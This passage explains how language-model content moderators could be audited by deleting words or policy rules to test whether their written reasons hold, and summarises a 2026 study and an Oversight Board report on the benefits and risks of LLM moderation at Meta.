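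These models are fast enough to make direct testing practical. At 50 milliseconds per run, deleting each word of a 23-word post in turn would take little more than a second, while LIME's default of 5,000 runs would take over four minutes if done one after another. A developer could also delete the policy's rules one at a time to see which deletions change the verdict. No ordinary classifier allows this test. The written reason could then draw on the results, mentioning "vermin" only if that word made a difference. The usual limits of deletion tests would still apply.

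Larger language models may make better decisions as well as write better prose. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reports that in earlier evaluations, proprietary language models detected harmful content more accurately than the best commercial tools, but had mixed results when checking content against community rules.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, is now examining this shift. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1, lists better explanations for users among the possible benefits of Meta's plans, along with fewer wrongful removals and less psychological harm to reviewers. The risks it lists include bias, hallucinations and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and plans to issue guidance for the whole industry.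 It has asked the public how companies should explain language-model decisions to users, handle appeals, and test and audit the systems. A counterfactual test of the reasons users receive would suit such an audit well, since it requires only submitting edited posts and reading the system's responses.
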